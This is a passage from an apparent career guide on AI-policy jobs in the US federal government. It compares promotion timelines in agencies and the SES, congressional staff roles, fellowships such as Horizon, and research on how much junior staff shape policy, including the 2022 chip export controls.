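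In this example, the Commerce analyst who starts work on 10 June 2027 enters at GS-9 with a master's degree. In the last column, she waits two extra years for each of her final two promotions. This wait is an assumption to show how delays add up, not a measured average.

| Grade | One promotion a year | Two slow promotions |
|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| GS-11 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
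| GS-12 | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| GS-13 | June 2030 | June 2030 |
| GS-14 | June 2031 | June 2033 |
| GS-15 | June 2032 | June 2036 |

Promotion slows at the higher grades because of how agencies design jobs. Many trainee posts have a built-in "career ladder", which lets a manager promote someone up to a set grade, often GS-12 or GS-13, without a new competition. To rise further, an analyst needs a vacancy. If the GS-14 in her office is happy there and far from retirement, she may have to wait years or move to another office. When a post does open, she has to compete with colleagues who have also been waiting.

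An analyst also needs the right kind of work during the year of experience that OPM requires for each step. A GS-13 who spends the year scheduling meetings about export rules may struggle to show that she is ready for GS-14, while a colleague who negotiated the text of those rules with other agencies will find it easy. In the commentary *OPM is ending a promotion rule, but agencies still have work*, Tarquinii (2026), who used to run a federal personnel office, argues that managers should pay closer attention to who gets these assignments. That seems right, and an ambitious analyst should probably care more about her next project than her next grade.

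An employee's pay can keep rising even if she is stuck at one grade. Each grade has ten pay steps, and employees move up a step every one to three years, depending on their current step. A GS-13 with a good salary and a pleasant office might not notice for some time that she has stopped gaining authority.

People can shorten the time it takes to reach a senior post by applying for higher-grade jobs in other agencies instead of waiting for a vacancy in their own. They can also work outside government first and enter at a higher grade, since OPM counts that experience. Someone who spends four years at an AI company and then joins at GS-13 may overtake a classmate who went straight into the civil service, and will know more about the technology.

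### The end of the 52-week rule

On 19 October 2026, OPM published a final rule abolishing time-in-grade, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Agencies may have to rewrite their promotion plans before they apply the rule, so employees close to a promotion may want to ask their personnel office when their agency will start. Agencies can also keep their own waiting periods.

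The rule dated from the Korean War. Congress passed the Whitten Amendment in 1950 to stop the civil service from filling up with highly graded staff, as had happened in the Second World War. The law expired in 1978, but the waiting period survived as a regulation. OPM proposed to drop it in 1994, 1995 and 2008. It issued a final rule in November 2008 but withdrew that rule the next summer, under a new president, before it took effect.

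OPM argues that the rule should be repealed because it rewards waiting. In an OPM statement, Kupor said that staff should be rewarded for "what they can do, not how long they have waited". The Senior Executives Association (2026) supports that goal, and its president said she had seen capable people held back for a year. OPM also points out that the rule applied unevenly. It did not cover excepted-service staff after 1978, and it did not apply to employees who competed for a job through a public advert. A GS-12 could therefore be eligible for a GS-13 job through a public advert but ineligible for the same job through an internal one.

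OPM's *Time-in-Grade Rule Eliminated* (2008) is the best record of the objections. It answers comments from seven agencies, five unions and dozens of individuals. Many feared that managers would promote their favourites. Others expected a bigger payroll or "grade creep", in which agencies fill up with people at high grades. One union wanted to keep the year so that supervisors could watch and train employees. OPM replied that managers already chose whom to promote, that candidates still had to qualify, and that the predictions about cost were speculative.

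A little evidence supports OPM's view. In an experiment at China Lake, a Navy weapons centre in California, the government replaced the grades with broad pay bands and dropped the waiting period. Staff there moved up more slowly than other federal employees, at least at first. But the bands also changed how people moved up, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agency keeps the grades and removes only the wait.

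The worry about favouritism deserves more weight in 2026 than it did in 2008. OPM's defence depends on laws that forbid improper promotions and on the bodies that enforce them, and the government has been weakening some of civil servants' protections.

Repeal will matter less for newcomers than it sounds, because the one-year experience requirement stays. It mainly helps people who joined below the grade they qualified for. For example, an engineer from an AI company who qualifies for GS-13 might accept a GS-12 job because it was the only vacancy. Her manager could now promote her after three months. A junior analyst might also gain some time if her office gives her harder work early and counts it towards a later promotion, but she shouldn't plan on it. Five years is still a sensible minimum for getting from GS-9 to GS-15.

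### How long senior executives have served

Most senior executives are in late middle age. In 2022, 26.6% of career members of the Senior Executive Service (SES) were over 60, and most of the others were in their fifties, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. In 1998, only 11.5% were over 60. The Office of Personnel Management's profile of the SES has more detail on length of service, but it is older and includes political appointees.

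| All SES members, fiscal 2018 | Age | Years of federal service |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter were below | 49.9 | 13.6 |
| Half were below | 55.0 | 23.4 |
| Three quarters were below | 59.8 | 30.6 |

These figures include all the years served by people already in the SES, many of whom were appointed long ago, so they don't show that promotion takes 23 years. An official who joined the SES after 15 years and stayed for another 16 would appear in the 2018 data with 31 years of service. Neither source reports how long people had served when they were appointed, which would be the useful figure.

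OPM's data allow a rough estimate of how long executives had served before their appointment. In fiscal 2018, 882 of 7,847 executives left, or about 11%. At that rate, the average executive stays for about nine years. If everyone stayed exactly that long, those in post at any moment would have been executives for 4.5 years on average. If some left quickly and others stayed for decades, that average would be closer to nine. Subtracting 4.5 to nine years from the average length of service, which was 22 years, leaves about 13 to 18 years at appointment. The data include political members, which makes the estimate less precise, so it shows the approximate scale and doesn't predict any one person's timeline.

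Some people reach the Senior Executive Service (SES) faster, as a quarter of all members had under 13.6 years of federal service. Even if every political and temporary member was in that quarter, at least one in six career executives was too. Some of them had probably worked outside government first. About 200 people a year enter career SES posts from outside government or from a different kind of job in another agency, though the number fell to 100 in fiscal 2018.

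The Commerce analyst would join the SES between 2040 and 2045 if it took her 13 to 18 years. If she started at 24, she would be 37 to 42 by then, which is young compared with the 2018 group.

Retirements could shorten the wait for a senior post. Of the executives in post at the end of fiscal 2020, 62% would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2025 and 80% by 2030. But many people stay on after they become eligible, and agencies don't have to replace those who leave. OPM has advised agencies to consider lowering their allocations of senior posts, according to Federal News Network's *OPM encourages agencies to consider reassigning SES members* (2025).

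The SES also favours managers over technical specialists. Programme management is its most common occupation. People in information technology jobs made up 3.4% of career members in 2022, up from 0.5% in 2002. An AI expert who wants to become an executive will need to spend some years running a team and a budget, with less time for technical work.

About 68% of executives had an advanced degree in 2018, a much higher share than among House staff. OPM treats this figure as a minimum because agencies rarely update education records after hiring someone. But the Justice Department has more executives than any other department, and many of its senior jobs require a law degree, so the figure overstates how much a degree helps in other fields.

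### Entering near the top

Outsiders can become political appointees without any of these promotions. Some take non-career posts in the SES, and the law limits those to 10% of all SES posts. Others hold Senate-confirmed positions or more junior posts as advisers and assistants.

These jobs turn over quickly when the presidency changes, as it did in 2017. The number of non-career executives fell from 736 in fiscal 2016, the last full year of the Obama administration, to 475 in fiscal 2017, then rose to 650 in fiscal 2018. Over the same three years, resignations from the whole SES rose from 228 to 825, then fell to 245. A new administration therefore hires hundreds of senior people within months but leaves many posts empty for a year or more, and nearly all the previous appointees have to find other work.

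Four officials who worked on AI took very different routes to their posts. The first two served under President Trump and the other two under President Biden.

| Official | First policy job | Senior post | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Deputy chief technology officer at the White House, 2017 | US chief technology officer, 2019 | 2 |
| Dean Ball | Think tank work, about 2014 | Senior adviser on AI at the White House science office, 2025 | About 11 |
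| Ben Buchanan | Research on cybersecurity policy, by 2017 | White House special adviser on AI, 2023 | At least 6 |
| Alan Estevez | Civilian job in a military transport command, 1981 | Assistant secretary of defense, 2011 | 30 |

Kratsios came from the investor Peter Thiel's firm, entered government at a senior level, and was a Senate-confirmed official within about two years. He left after his party lost the 2020 election and worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data. He returned in 2025 to lead the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

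Ball worked on other subjects for most of his career and began writing regularly about AI policy only in 2024. He joined the White House in April 2025, helped draft the AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI policy document, and left in August. Buchanan moved from Georgetown University to the White House in 2021 and took charge of AI two years later. He left when the Biden administration ended in January 2025.

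Estevez came closest to following the career route. He spent 36 years in the Defense Department, becoming an assistant secretary after 30. In April 2022 he took over the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China six months later. By then he had spent about 41 years in or close to public service, mostly working on logistics.

These cases are a poor guide to anyone's chances, because they include only people who succeeded. Many others went to think tanks or worked on losing campaigns and were never offered a White House job. Working out the odds would require a list of everyone who started in a given year, including those who gave up. The table also understates how long Kratsios took, because it leaves out the years he spent building contacts in business.

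Even so, the political route is clearly faster for those who get in. Someone who finishes a master's in 2027 could work on a presidential campaign in 2028 and join the new administration in January 2029, when the Commerce analyst would be a GS-11. The campaign worker would probably start as a junior appointee, with more access to decisions than an analyst but little formal power. If their candidate lost, they would need to find another job.

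### Less job security since 2025

The slow climb used to come with a secure job, but civil servants can count on that less than they once could.

The first losses came from cuts in 2025, when the administration ran a deferred resignation programme that paid people to stay on leave until they left. OPM has since made the practice permanent, according to Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026). The new rule also sets out when an agency can refuse to let people withdraw a resignation. Losing senior colleagues can create openings for those who remain, unless the agency abolishes the posts, but it also leaves fewer people to teach newcomers how the agency works.

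The dismissals of probationary staff that affected the AI Talent Surge also included some people with long careers who had recently moved to a new post and started probation again. Changing agencies is one of the best ways to get promoted, so an employee may have to choose between promotion and job security. Anyone with such an offer can ask whether it comes with a new probation period.

The biggest change for policy staff is Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career employees in "policy-influencing" positions. A presidential document in the Federal Register (2026) requires agencies to fill these jobs on merit, not political affiliation, but exempts them from the procedures that normally protect employees from dismissal. Since 9 March 2026, the president has been able to turn such staff into at-will employees, as Hsu (2026) reported in *It's about to get easier for Trump to fire federal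 workers*.

The rule could affect about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*. The institute opposes the rule. The share is likely to be far higher among AI policy staff, because their job is to influence policy. The rule may cover an official who decides how to respond to model tests but not the analyst who runs them.

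Kupor defended the new category at a press conference, arguing that staff may disagree with the president's priorities but may not work to undermine them (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). He has a point, since every administration needs its staff to carry out lawful orders. But an AI specialist's job often includes telling superiors that a plan won't work, and a nervous manager could mistake that for resistance. People in the category lose the standard appeal, though they can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation. Unions and a group representing environmental employees are challenging the rule, and updated their case in March 2026.

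Staff outside the category have also lost some protection. OPM can now remove employees of other agencies over their conduct or suitability, and those employees have few ways to appeal (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*). Four more regulations, issued a month later, move several kinds of appeal to OPM from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency created to hear them (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). OPM also wants agencies to put performance ahead of length of service when they choose whom to lay off, which could help a talented newcomer if managers rate people fairly.

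Most of these changes come from orders and regulations, so a later president could reverse or extend them. On the slower schedule, the Commerce analyst would reach GS-15 in June 2036, after the 2029 and 2033 inaugurations. She would be wise to keep some savings and stay in touch with people at think tanks and AI companies, in case she has to leave before then.

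## Is Congress a faster way in?

Congress is usually faster to enter than an agency, because an office can fill a vacancy within weeks and most new staff don't need a clearance. Someone who starts in an entry-level job may cover AI for a member after a year or two. But the jobs are much less secure, and promotion is quick largely because so many people leave. Many technical people come in through fellowships funded by outside organizations, which pay better but can take ten months from application to first day.

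### How offices hire

Members of Congress set their own employment policies (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Staff*, 2025), and the House alone has several hundred separate employers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Positions with Members and Committees*). These offices don't use GS grades or need a hiring committee to approve each vacancy. A chief of staff who meets a good candidate can offer them the job the next day.

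There seems to be no congressional figure comparable to the 101-day average for agencies. However, people who put a résumé in the Senate's résumé bank must be ready to start within a month, according to Villanova University's *Launching Your Career in the Legislative Branch*. On average, agencies take longer than that just to get someone from an accepted offer to a first day.

Party loyalty matters from the first application. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Employment Resources* lists separate job banks for House Democrats and House Republicans. 80,000 Hours warns that past ties to a party, including donations, effectively lock people into that party for many roles. A student who volunteers on a campaign has therefore started to choose a party, perhaps without meaning to.

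Contacts matter about as much. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington to have 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings. Campaign work is another way to meet people, and it can lead directly to a job if the candidate wins.

The search can still be slow even when an office decides quickly. NOTUS interviewed a former Kamala Harris staffer who had applied for 70 jobs since a layoff, 25 of them on Capitol Hill. The staffer described spending hours on writing tests and interviews, then hearing that the office was going in "another direction". Anyone planning to enter this way should probably expect to look for months, even though the job they get may start within days.

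### From staff assistant to committee staff

The usual first job is staff assistant, which means answering phones and greeting visitors. The table combines two Congressional Research Service studies of House members' offices. The years come from a study of pay records from 2006 to 2016. The pay comes from *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025) and is in 2025 dollars.

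| Job | Main work | Median years in the post so far | Median pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Runs the front desk and helps colleagues | 0.9 | $58,920 |
| Legislative correspondent | Drafts replies to constituents | 0.8 | $66,866 |
| Legislative assistant | Covers several policy subjects | 1.2 | $78,605 |
| Legislative director | Runs the member's policy team | 1.7 | $120,715 |
| Chief of staff | Runs the whole office | 2.8 | $192,456 |

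The researchers measured how long people had held their jobs as of 31 March, so someone halfway through a two-year stint counts as one year. The total for the first three posts, 2.9 years, therefore understates how long it takes to become a legislative director. If people were typically halfway through their stints, the true figure would be nearer six years. The estimate of about four and a half years from the 2019 House survey falls between the two and is probably the best guess.

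An agency analyst who entered at GS-9 and won every promotion on time would be a GS-14 after four and a half years, leading the drafting on one subject. So Congress isn't obviously faster at that stage. Most of its advantage comes at the start, when a congressional aide is already briefing a member while the agency applicant is still waiting for a start date. The aide never gains formal authority, since only members vote, but that doesn't settle how much staff can change without it.

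The next step after legislative director, or sometimes instead of it, is a committee job. In 2024, the median professional staff member on a House committee earned $120,873, a counsel $147,428 and a staff director $216,522. A legislative assistant who became a professional staff member on a committee could expect a raise of about 50%. Committee jobs are harder to get, and 80,000 Hours suggests working first for a member who is active on AI.

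House pay has improved since the 2019 survey used to compare Ruth and Dan. Legislative directors and their deputies averaged roughly $106,000 in that survey, in 2025 dollars, and the 2024 median is about 14% higher. Some of that difference may arise because the older figure is an average and includes deputies. Without a pay scale, pay can also fall. The median for senior professional staff on House committees dropped 11% after inflation between 2023 and 2024.

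### Why people leave

Between 2006 and 2016, about 41% of legislative assistants at any given time had been in the post for less than a year, and only 5% for five years or more. This turnover helps newcomers, because someone has to take over each departing assistant's subjects, which may include AI. It is less good for Congress, which has to keep training new people in the same subjects.

These figures don't measure how many people leave Congress, because a promotion also ends someone's time in a post. They also don't show turnover getting worse, since the median time in a post stayed about the same for 13 of the 16 jobs in the study and rose for the other three. In the Senate, staff were more often staying longer, according to a summary on LegBranch, *How Long Do House and Senate Staff Stay In Their Jobs?* (2016). High turnover in Congress looks long-standing, although the data end in 2016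 and a lot has happened there since.

Pay is one likely cause. A staff assistant on $58,920 earns $4,910 a month before tax. One-bedroom flats in Washington commonly cost $2,000 a month or more, at least 41% of that income, so many junior staff share housing or get help from their parents. Even a legislative assistant earns less than the bottom of the GS-11 range in the White House economist advert. The CRS study found that people left lower-paid jobs sooner, but those are also the entry-level jobs, which people expect to leave anyway, so the study can't show how many would have stayed for another $10,000.

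**Losing the boss** is the other main risk. On average, about 69 House members, or roughly one in six, left in each two-year Congress between 1993 and 2014, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Closing a Congressional Office* (2014). The number ranged from 45 to 104 and includes retirements, defeats, resignations and deaths. A job applicant can judge the risk for a particular member by checking how close the member's last election was, and whether the member is nearing retirement or talking about running for another office.

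How long staff have to find another job also depends on how the member leaves. When a term ends, the staff's pay normally stops on 2 January. If a House member resigns or dies mid-term, the staff keep their jobs under the Clerk of the House until voters elect a successor, which can take months. A senator's staff get up to 60 days. Retirement is usually easier on staff than defeat, because most members announce it well before the election.

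### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms and take over in January 2027, according to the Associated Press report *Congress returns to a changed Washington after GOP's election wipeout*, published by KSL. Their staff on the House Judiciary Committee advertised for lawyers and professional staff the day after the vote, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026). That left 60 days before the new Congress. An agency that started hiring the same day and met its 80-day hiring target would have finished almost three weeks after the new Congress began.

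Staff of defeated Republicans had the same 60 days to find other work. In past transitions, departing House members had to clear their Washington offices by noon on 1 December. Each then got a cubicle for the member and one other person, so most of the staff had nowhere to sit for their last month. The House helps with job searches and passes résumés to newly elected members. But Democrats gained more than two dozen House seats, and few of the Democrats who won them will want to hire Republican policy staff.

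Committee staff can lose their jobs even if every member they work for is re-elected, because their party gets less of the committee's money if it loses the majority. *Senate Committee Funding Requests and Authorizations, 106th-119th Congresses* (Brudnick, 2026) describes the Senate's formula. Senators first take out the cost of shared clerical staff. The majority then gets 10% of the remaining salary money, and the parties divide the other 90% in proportion to their seats. The minority's share can't fall below 40%.

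With the outgoing Senate's 53 to 47 split, the majority's share is 10% plus 53% of the remaining 90%, or 57.7%, and the minority's is 42.3%. The table shows a hypothetical in which the two parties swap seat numbers, not the actual result.

| Share of committee salary money | Before | After | Change in the party's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 42.3% | 57.7% | Up 36% |
| Republicans | 57.7% | 42.3% | Down 27% |

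The Senate Commerce Committee, one of the most active on AI, could spend $10.7 million in the year to September 2026. If $9 million of that went on the salaries the parties share, the swap would move about $1.4 million, enough to pay nine people $150,000 each. The 40% floor would limit the loss in a landslide, but it only matters once the majority has 56 seats.

Losing control of the Senate used to cut a party's committee budgets more than it does now. In the 1990s, most Senate committees gave two-thirds of their money to the majority, so a party that lost control lost half its budget. The House has traditionally used roughly the same split. If Democrats won the House and its Judiciary Committee kept that split and its 2025 spending of $13.1 million, their share would rise from about $4.4 million to $8.7 million, and the Republicans' share would fall by the same amount.

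The current Senate committee funding resolution runs until 28 February 2027, and senators usually agree the next one in the first few months of a Congress, so some hiring will probably continue into the spring. Staff who lose their jobs may get some pay while they look for work, under a Senate provision for employees displaced by a change in leadership. A resolution of the 117th Congress extended or adjusted that provision to cover committee staff, among others.

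Some of these openings may not suit an AI specialist. *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) reports that the first wave is for investigations of the Trump administration, for which the new majority mainly needs lawyers. One former Senate counsel Macagnone interviewed asked recruits whether they were prepared "to not sleep very much". An investigator might examine how an agency bought an AI system, but someone who wants to write AI law would do better to look first at committees with power over it, such as Commerce, and at new members who campaigned on AI.

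Applicants will also face a lot of competition. Lawmakers and experts on Congress are urging former agency employees to apply for thousands of staff jobs, arguing that people with agency experience can improve oversight and the way programmes run (Newhouse, 2026, *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*). That seems right for AI too, since someone who helped run export controls until 2025 is more likely than a 24-year-old legislative assistant to know which parts of a new bill an agency would struggle to carry out.

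For Republicans, the timing is poor in Congress but better in the executive branch, since their party keeps the White House until at least January 2029. A displaced committee aide with AI experience could become a political appointee. 80,000 Hours still considers a minority job good career capital, meaning skills and contacts that help later, and the next election is only two years away.

### Fellowships for technical people

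A machine learning engineer with ten years' experience is unlikely to want a job answering phones, but outside-funded fellowships let such people skip the lower posts. The best-known one for AI is the Horizon Fellowship. The terms below are from its call for applications for 2027, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

| Level | Usual experience | Length | Base pay | Placement |
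|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years' work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least 3 years' relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Congress, agencies or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years' work, with leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Congress, agencies or think tanks |

Fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for training, and some can renew for a second term. A standard fellow in a House office earns more than the median legislative director, who may well be their supervisor. New graduates can't use a junior fellowship to work in Congress, as the last column shows.

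Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which applicants can show through research, work or serious self-study. It doesn't require a particular degree or any policy experience. It tests applicants with written questions, interviews and a short paid task.

Horizon's fellowship takes a long time to start. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time from January to March, look for a host office in April and May, and typically start in the summer. Someone who starts on 1 July 2027 will have waited ten months from the application deadline, about three times the average wait for a federal agency. Fellows can keep their old jobs during the training and know by December whether they have a place, which makes the wait easier. Horizon also has a separate, quicker programme for experienced people.

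Horizon reports that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. The placement rate is believable because a Horizon fellow costs the host almost nothing, whereas finalists in the old Presidential Management Fellows programme needed an agency with money to pay them. The job figure is harder to interpret because Horizon picks people who are already good at their work and want a policy career, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway. Applicants rejected at the last stage would make a useful comparison.

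Places are scarce. Horizon doesn't give a cohort size in the call, but it puts its whole community of fellows and alumni at just over 100, which suggests a few dozen places a year at most. There are two main alternatives in Congress:

- **TechCongress** places engineers, computer scientists and other technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year and in small groups. It cares more about technical experience than about a doctorate.
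- **The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS)**, a large scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Applicants normally need US citizenship and a doctorate, or an engineering master's with three years' work. Applications have usually closed around the start of November for a start the following September, so this takes about ten months as well. In most years a few dozen fellows have gone to Congress and many more to agencies.

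### The dispute over who pays

Private funding of people who help write laws makes some critics uneasy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding Horizon while its fellows worked in congressional offices involved in AI policy. Critics argued that this network was steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also pointed to the foundation's ties to leading AI companies, which might benefit from strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. (80,000 Hours, which recommends fellowships like this one, has also received a lot of its money from Open Philanthropy.)

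Horizon responds that the host organisation fully supervises and directs a fellow's work. A fellow in a senator's office takes orders from the senator's staff, and the senator can ignore the fellow's advice. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and the offices decide whether to take them.

That is a good answer to the charge that funders give fellows instructions, but it doesn't address selection. If a programme mostly picks people who already worry about catastrophic risks, nobody has to tell them what to say in a meeting. A fellow whose salary ends after 12 months may also have a reason not to annoy the funder, because they may hope for their next job at an organisation it supports.

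An office without a fellow, though, may get its technical explanations from company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the result. A privately funded fellow who works under a member's supervision seems better than no specialist, provided the office knows who is paying. More funders with different views would help, as would a larger congressional budget for technical staff. A proper test would compare the AI bills and amendments of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one.

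### State legislatures

People who can't or don't want to move to Washington can work on AI policy in a state capital. According to 80,000 Hours, states move much faster than the federal government and fewer people compete for the jobs. It lists California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state as the most promising. A law in a large state can affect companies far beyond it, and experience in state policy is useful to anyone who later applies to Congress. The main risk is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For example, a staff member could spend two years getting an AI safety law through the California legislature, and Congress could then override it with a provision in the annual defence bill.

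## How much can junior and mid-level staff change AI policy?

Junior and mid-level staff can often change the details of an AI policy, and sometimes its timing, but they rarely choose its direction. In the House of Representatives, staff account for roughly 40% of the gap between offices that put their names to many bills and those that put their names to few. The evidence on AI policy comes from a handful of cases, and the publicly named staff were mostly mid-career experts, not recent graduates.

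### How staff get influence

Members of Congress can't read most of what they vote on. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, point out that members take positions on hundreds of proposals, many of them obscure or technical, while spending half or more of their time raising money. So an aide usually reads the bill, talks to the interested parties and writes a recommendation. For a bill that would make companies report serious AI accidents, the aide might offer three options: support it, oppose it, or support it if the reports stay confidential. A member with only ten minutes will probably pick one of these rather than think of a fourth.

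Whoever drafts a rule also has to turn a general aim into definitions and numbers. In October 2022, for example, the Commerce Department wanted to keep the best AI chips out of China, so its staff had to define which chips those were. They decided that a chip would need a licence only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 chip scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and also met the data-transfer threshold. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing score but a transfer rate of about 400 gigabytes per second, and could sell it without a licence.

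President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, unless the department set a different threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for its rules on the most capable models. An adviser who had persuaded colleagues to use 10^25 in the order would have made it cover more models, sooner. Executive orders carry only the president's name, so the text doesn't show who chose the threshold or what someone else in the same job would have chosen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

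Staff also filter what reaches their bosses, partly by choosing whom to meet. Good data on who gets those meetings seem to be scarce, but Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, show why those choices could matter. In 2016 they asked 101 senior congressional staff to guess how many of their constituents supported five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from large polls. About 91% of the staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups tended to be less accurate.

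In an experiment within the same survey, staff were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. Fewer than 10% of the staff invited took part, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues measured what staff believed, not how they affected legislation. None of the five policies concerned AI, but they were familiar issues on which Congress had recently considered bills. An aide who has heard about AI mainly from AI companies could easily misjudge what voters think of it.

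Some important choices come later, when an agency carries out a policy. For example, an analyst who picks the tasks for the classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities could influence which models fall under the June 2026 executive order's voluntary framework. If she tested only attacks on old banking software, a model that was very good at breaking into phones might score too low to be included.

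### What studies of Congress have found

Bills carry members' names, so researchers can't look up which aide wrote which bill. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, instead followed about 2,800 House staff who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If an office produces more bills after an aide arrives, and her old office produces fewer after she leaves, she was probably responsible for some of the difference.

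By one estimate, staff account for about 40% of the gap in bills between offices above and below the median. If one office sponsored 30 new bills in a quarter and another sponsored ten, staff would explain about eight of the extra 20. The effect appears in the quarter when an aide changes offices, with no sign of a trend beforehand, which makes it less likely that good aides were joining offices that were already improving. The effect also disappears from the old office as soon as the aide leaves, so an aide who wants a lasting effect needs to get something passed.

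The estimate varies with the method, from 37% to 49% in the main versions and up to about 65% when Kao and Ji include staff who never changed offices. A bigger problem is that they count every bill a member co-sponsored from the start, including bills that another office may have written. An aide who agrees to every request for her boss to co-sponsor a bill would look productive, and most bills die in committee anyway. But staff also explained about 40% of the gap in a score that gives more weight to important bills and to progress towards becoming law, although the figure was 29% with one method.

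Kao and Ji's results by job title are encouraging for newcomers. Legislative assistants and directors add three to four times as much to an office's bills as they would in a typical non-legislative job there, while chiefs of staff add only about 0.3 times as much. Kao and Ji also found no clear benefit from years of experience in Congress. Someone who enjoys writing bills may therefore do less of it after a promotion to chief of staff, though that job brings other kinds of power, such as deciding which bills the office works on.

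Staff have much less effect on ideology. Members accounted for about 70% of the left-right differences between offices' bills, but staff accounted for about 80% of the differences on issues that don't divide neatly by party. AI may still be one of those issues, because both parties are internally divided over it, but that could change quickly once party leaders take firm positions.

Montgomery and Nyhan used data from 1997 to 2010 to compare the votes of House members who had employed the same aide within a few years of each other. These members voted more alike than their party, district and personal characteristics would predict, but the effect was tiny. If one member's ideology score moved by a full point, a linked member's score would move by about 0.03. Members who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, were also slightly more alike in how well they moved bills forward.

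Offices with similar views might hire the same people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with lower-level staff, who should have little effect on votes or bills, and found no reliable link. That supports their explanation, but the results were too imprecise to rule out the alternative. Even if the whole effect is real, an aide probably can't turn a member against their party on AI.

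An experienced aide seems to help some members much more than others. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, added up the years each House member's legislative staff had worked in Congress and compared the total with a score for how far the member's bills got (the average score is 1).

| Member | Change in staff experience | Change in the member's score |
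|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | 7.5 more years in total | Up by about 1 point |
| First-term member | 5 more years in total | Up by about 11% |
| Member who isn't a chair, on average | More years | No clear change |

A chair with more experienced personal staff therefore got more done, and the extra was about as much as an average member's total. The first-term result is less certain, with a plausible range from just above zero to 21%. Crosson and colleagues compared members with themselves over time, which accounts for some members always being keener on lawmaking than others, but not for chairs hiring experienced staff because a big bill is coming. They also found no benefit from a larger staff, so an office probably gains more by keeping one very experienced aide than by hiring two new ones.

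In 1995 the House abolished the organisations that gave groups of members extra shared staff, and the leaders of those groups lost aides almost overnight. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes how this hurt their effectiveness as lawmakers. They hadn't chosen to lose these staff, which makes this a fairer test of how much staff matter than most comparisons. But the Republicans took over the House at the same time, so some of the damage to Democrats probably came from losing their majority.

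### The 2022 chip controls

The October 2022 chip controls are probably the best example of staff driving a major AI policy. President Biden's staff spent much of his first two years preparing them, and he had signed off by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* recounts that two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, came to Alan Estevez about the plan soon after he took over BIS that spring.

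Neither Chhabra nor Matheny was junior. Chhabra led work on technology at the National Security Council, and Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. Several former officials said that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to getting the controls through. Estevez recalled that the two of them "argued all the time" but agreed on the direction (*Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*). BIS's Regulatory Policy team writes the bureau's regulations. In *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm ArentFox Schiff joked that the new controls explained why the team had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

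If someone else had held Estevez's job, the controls would probably still have happened, because Biden had approved them before Estevez arrived. Chhabra's effect is harder to judge. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei, so some further action was likely. But a less determined official might have taken another year to get the agencies to agree. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and Chinese companies could have bought it freely during that year.

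A different drafter could have mattered too. Commerce updated the rule in October 2023 to close loopholes, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes, and the A800 then needed a licence. Someone who spotted the problem with the transfer-rate test in September 2022 and persuaded their boss to drop the test might have prevented about a year of A800 sales. But the test may have been a deliberate compromise, since officials knew the controls could hurt American companies. In that case, a drafter who noticed the gap would have been told to leave it.

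### The 2025 AI Action Plan

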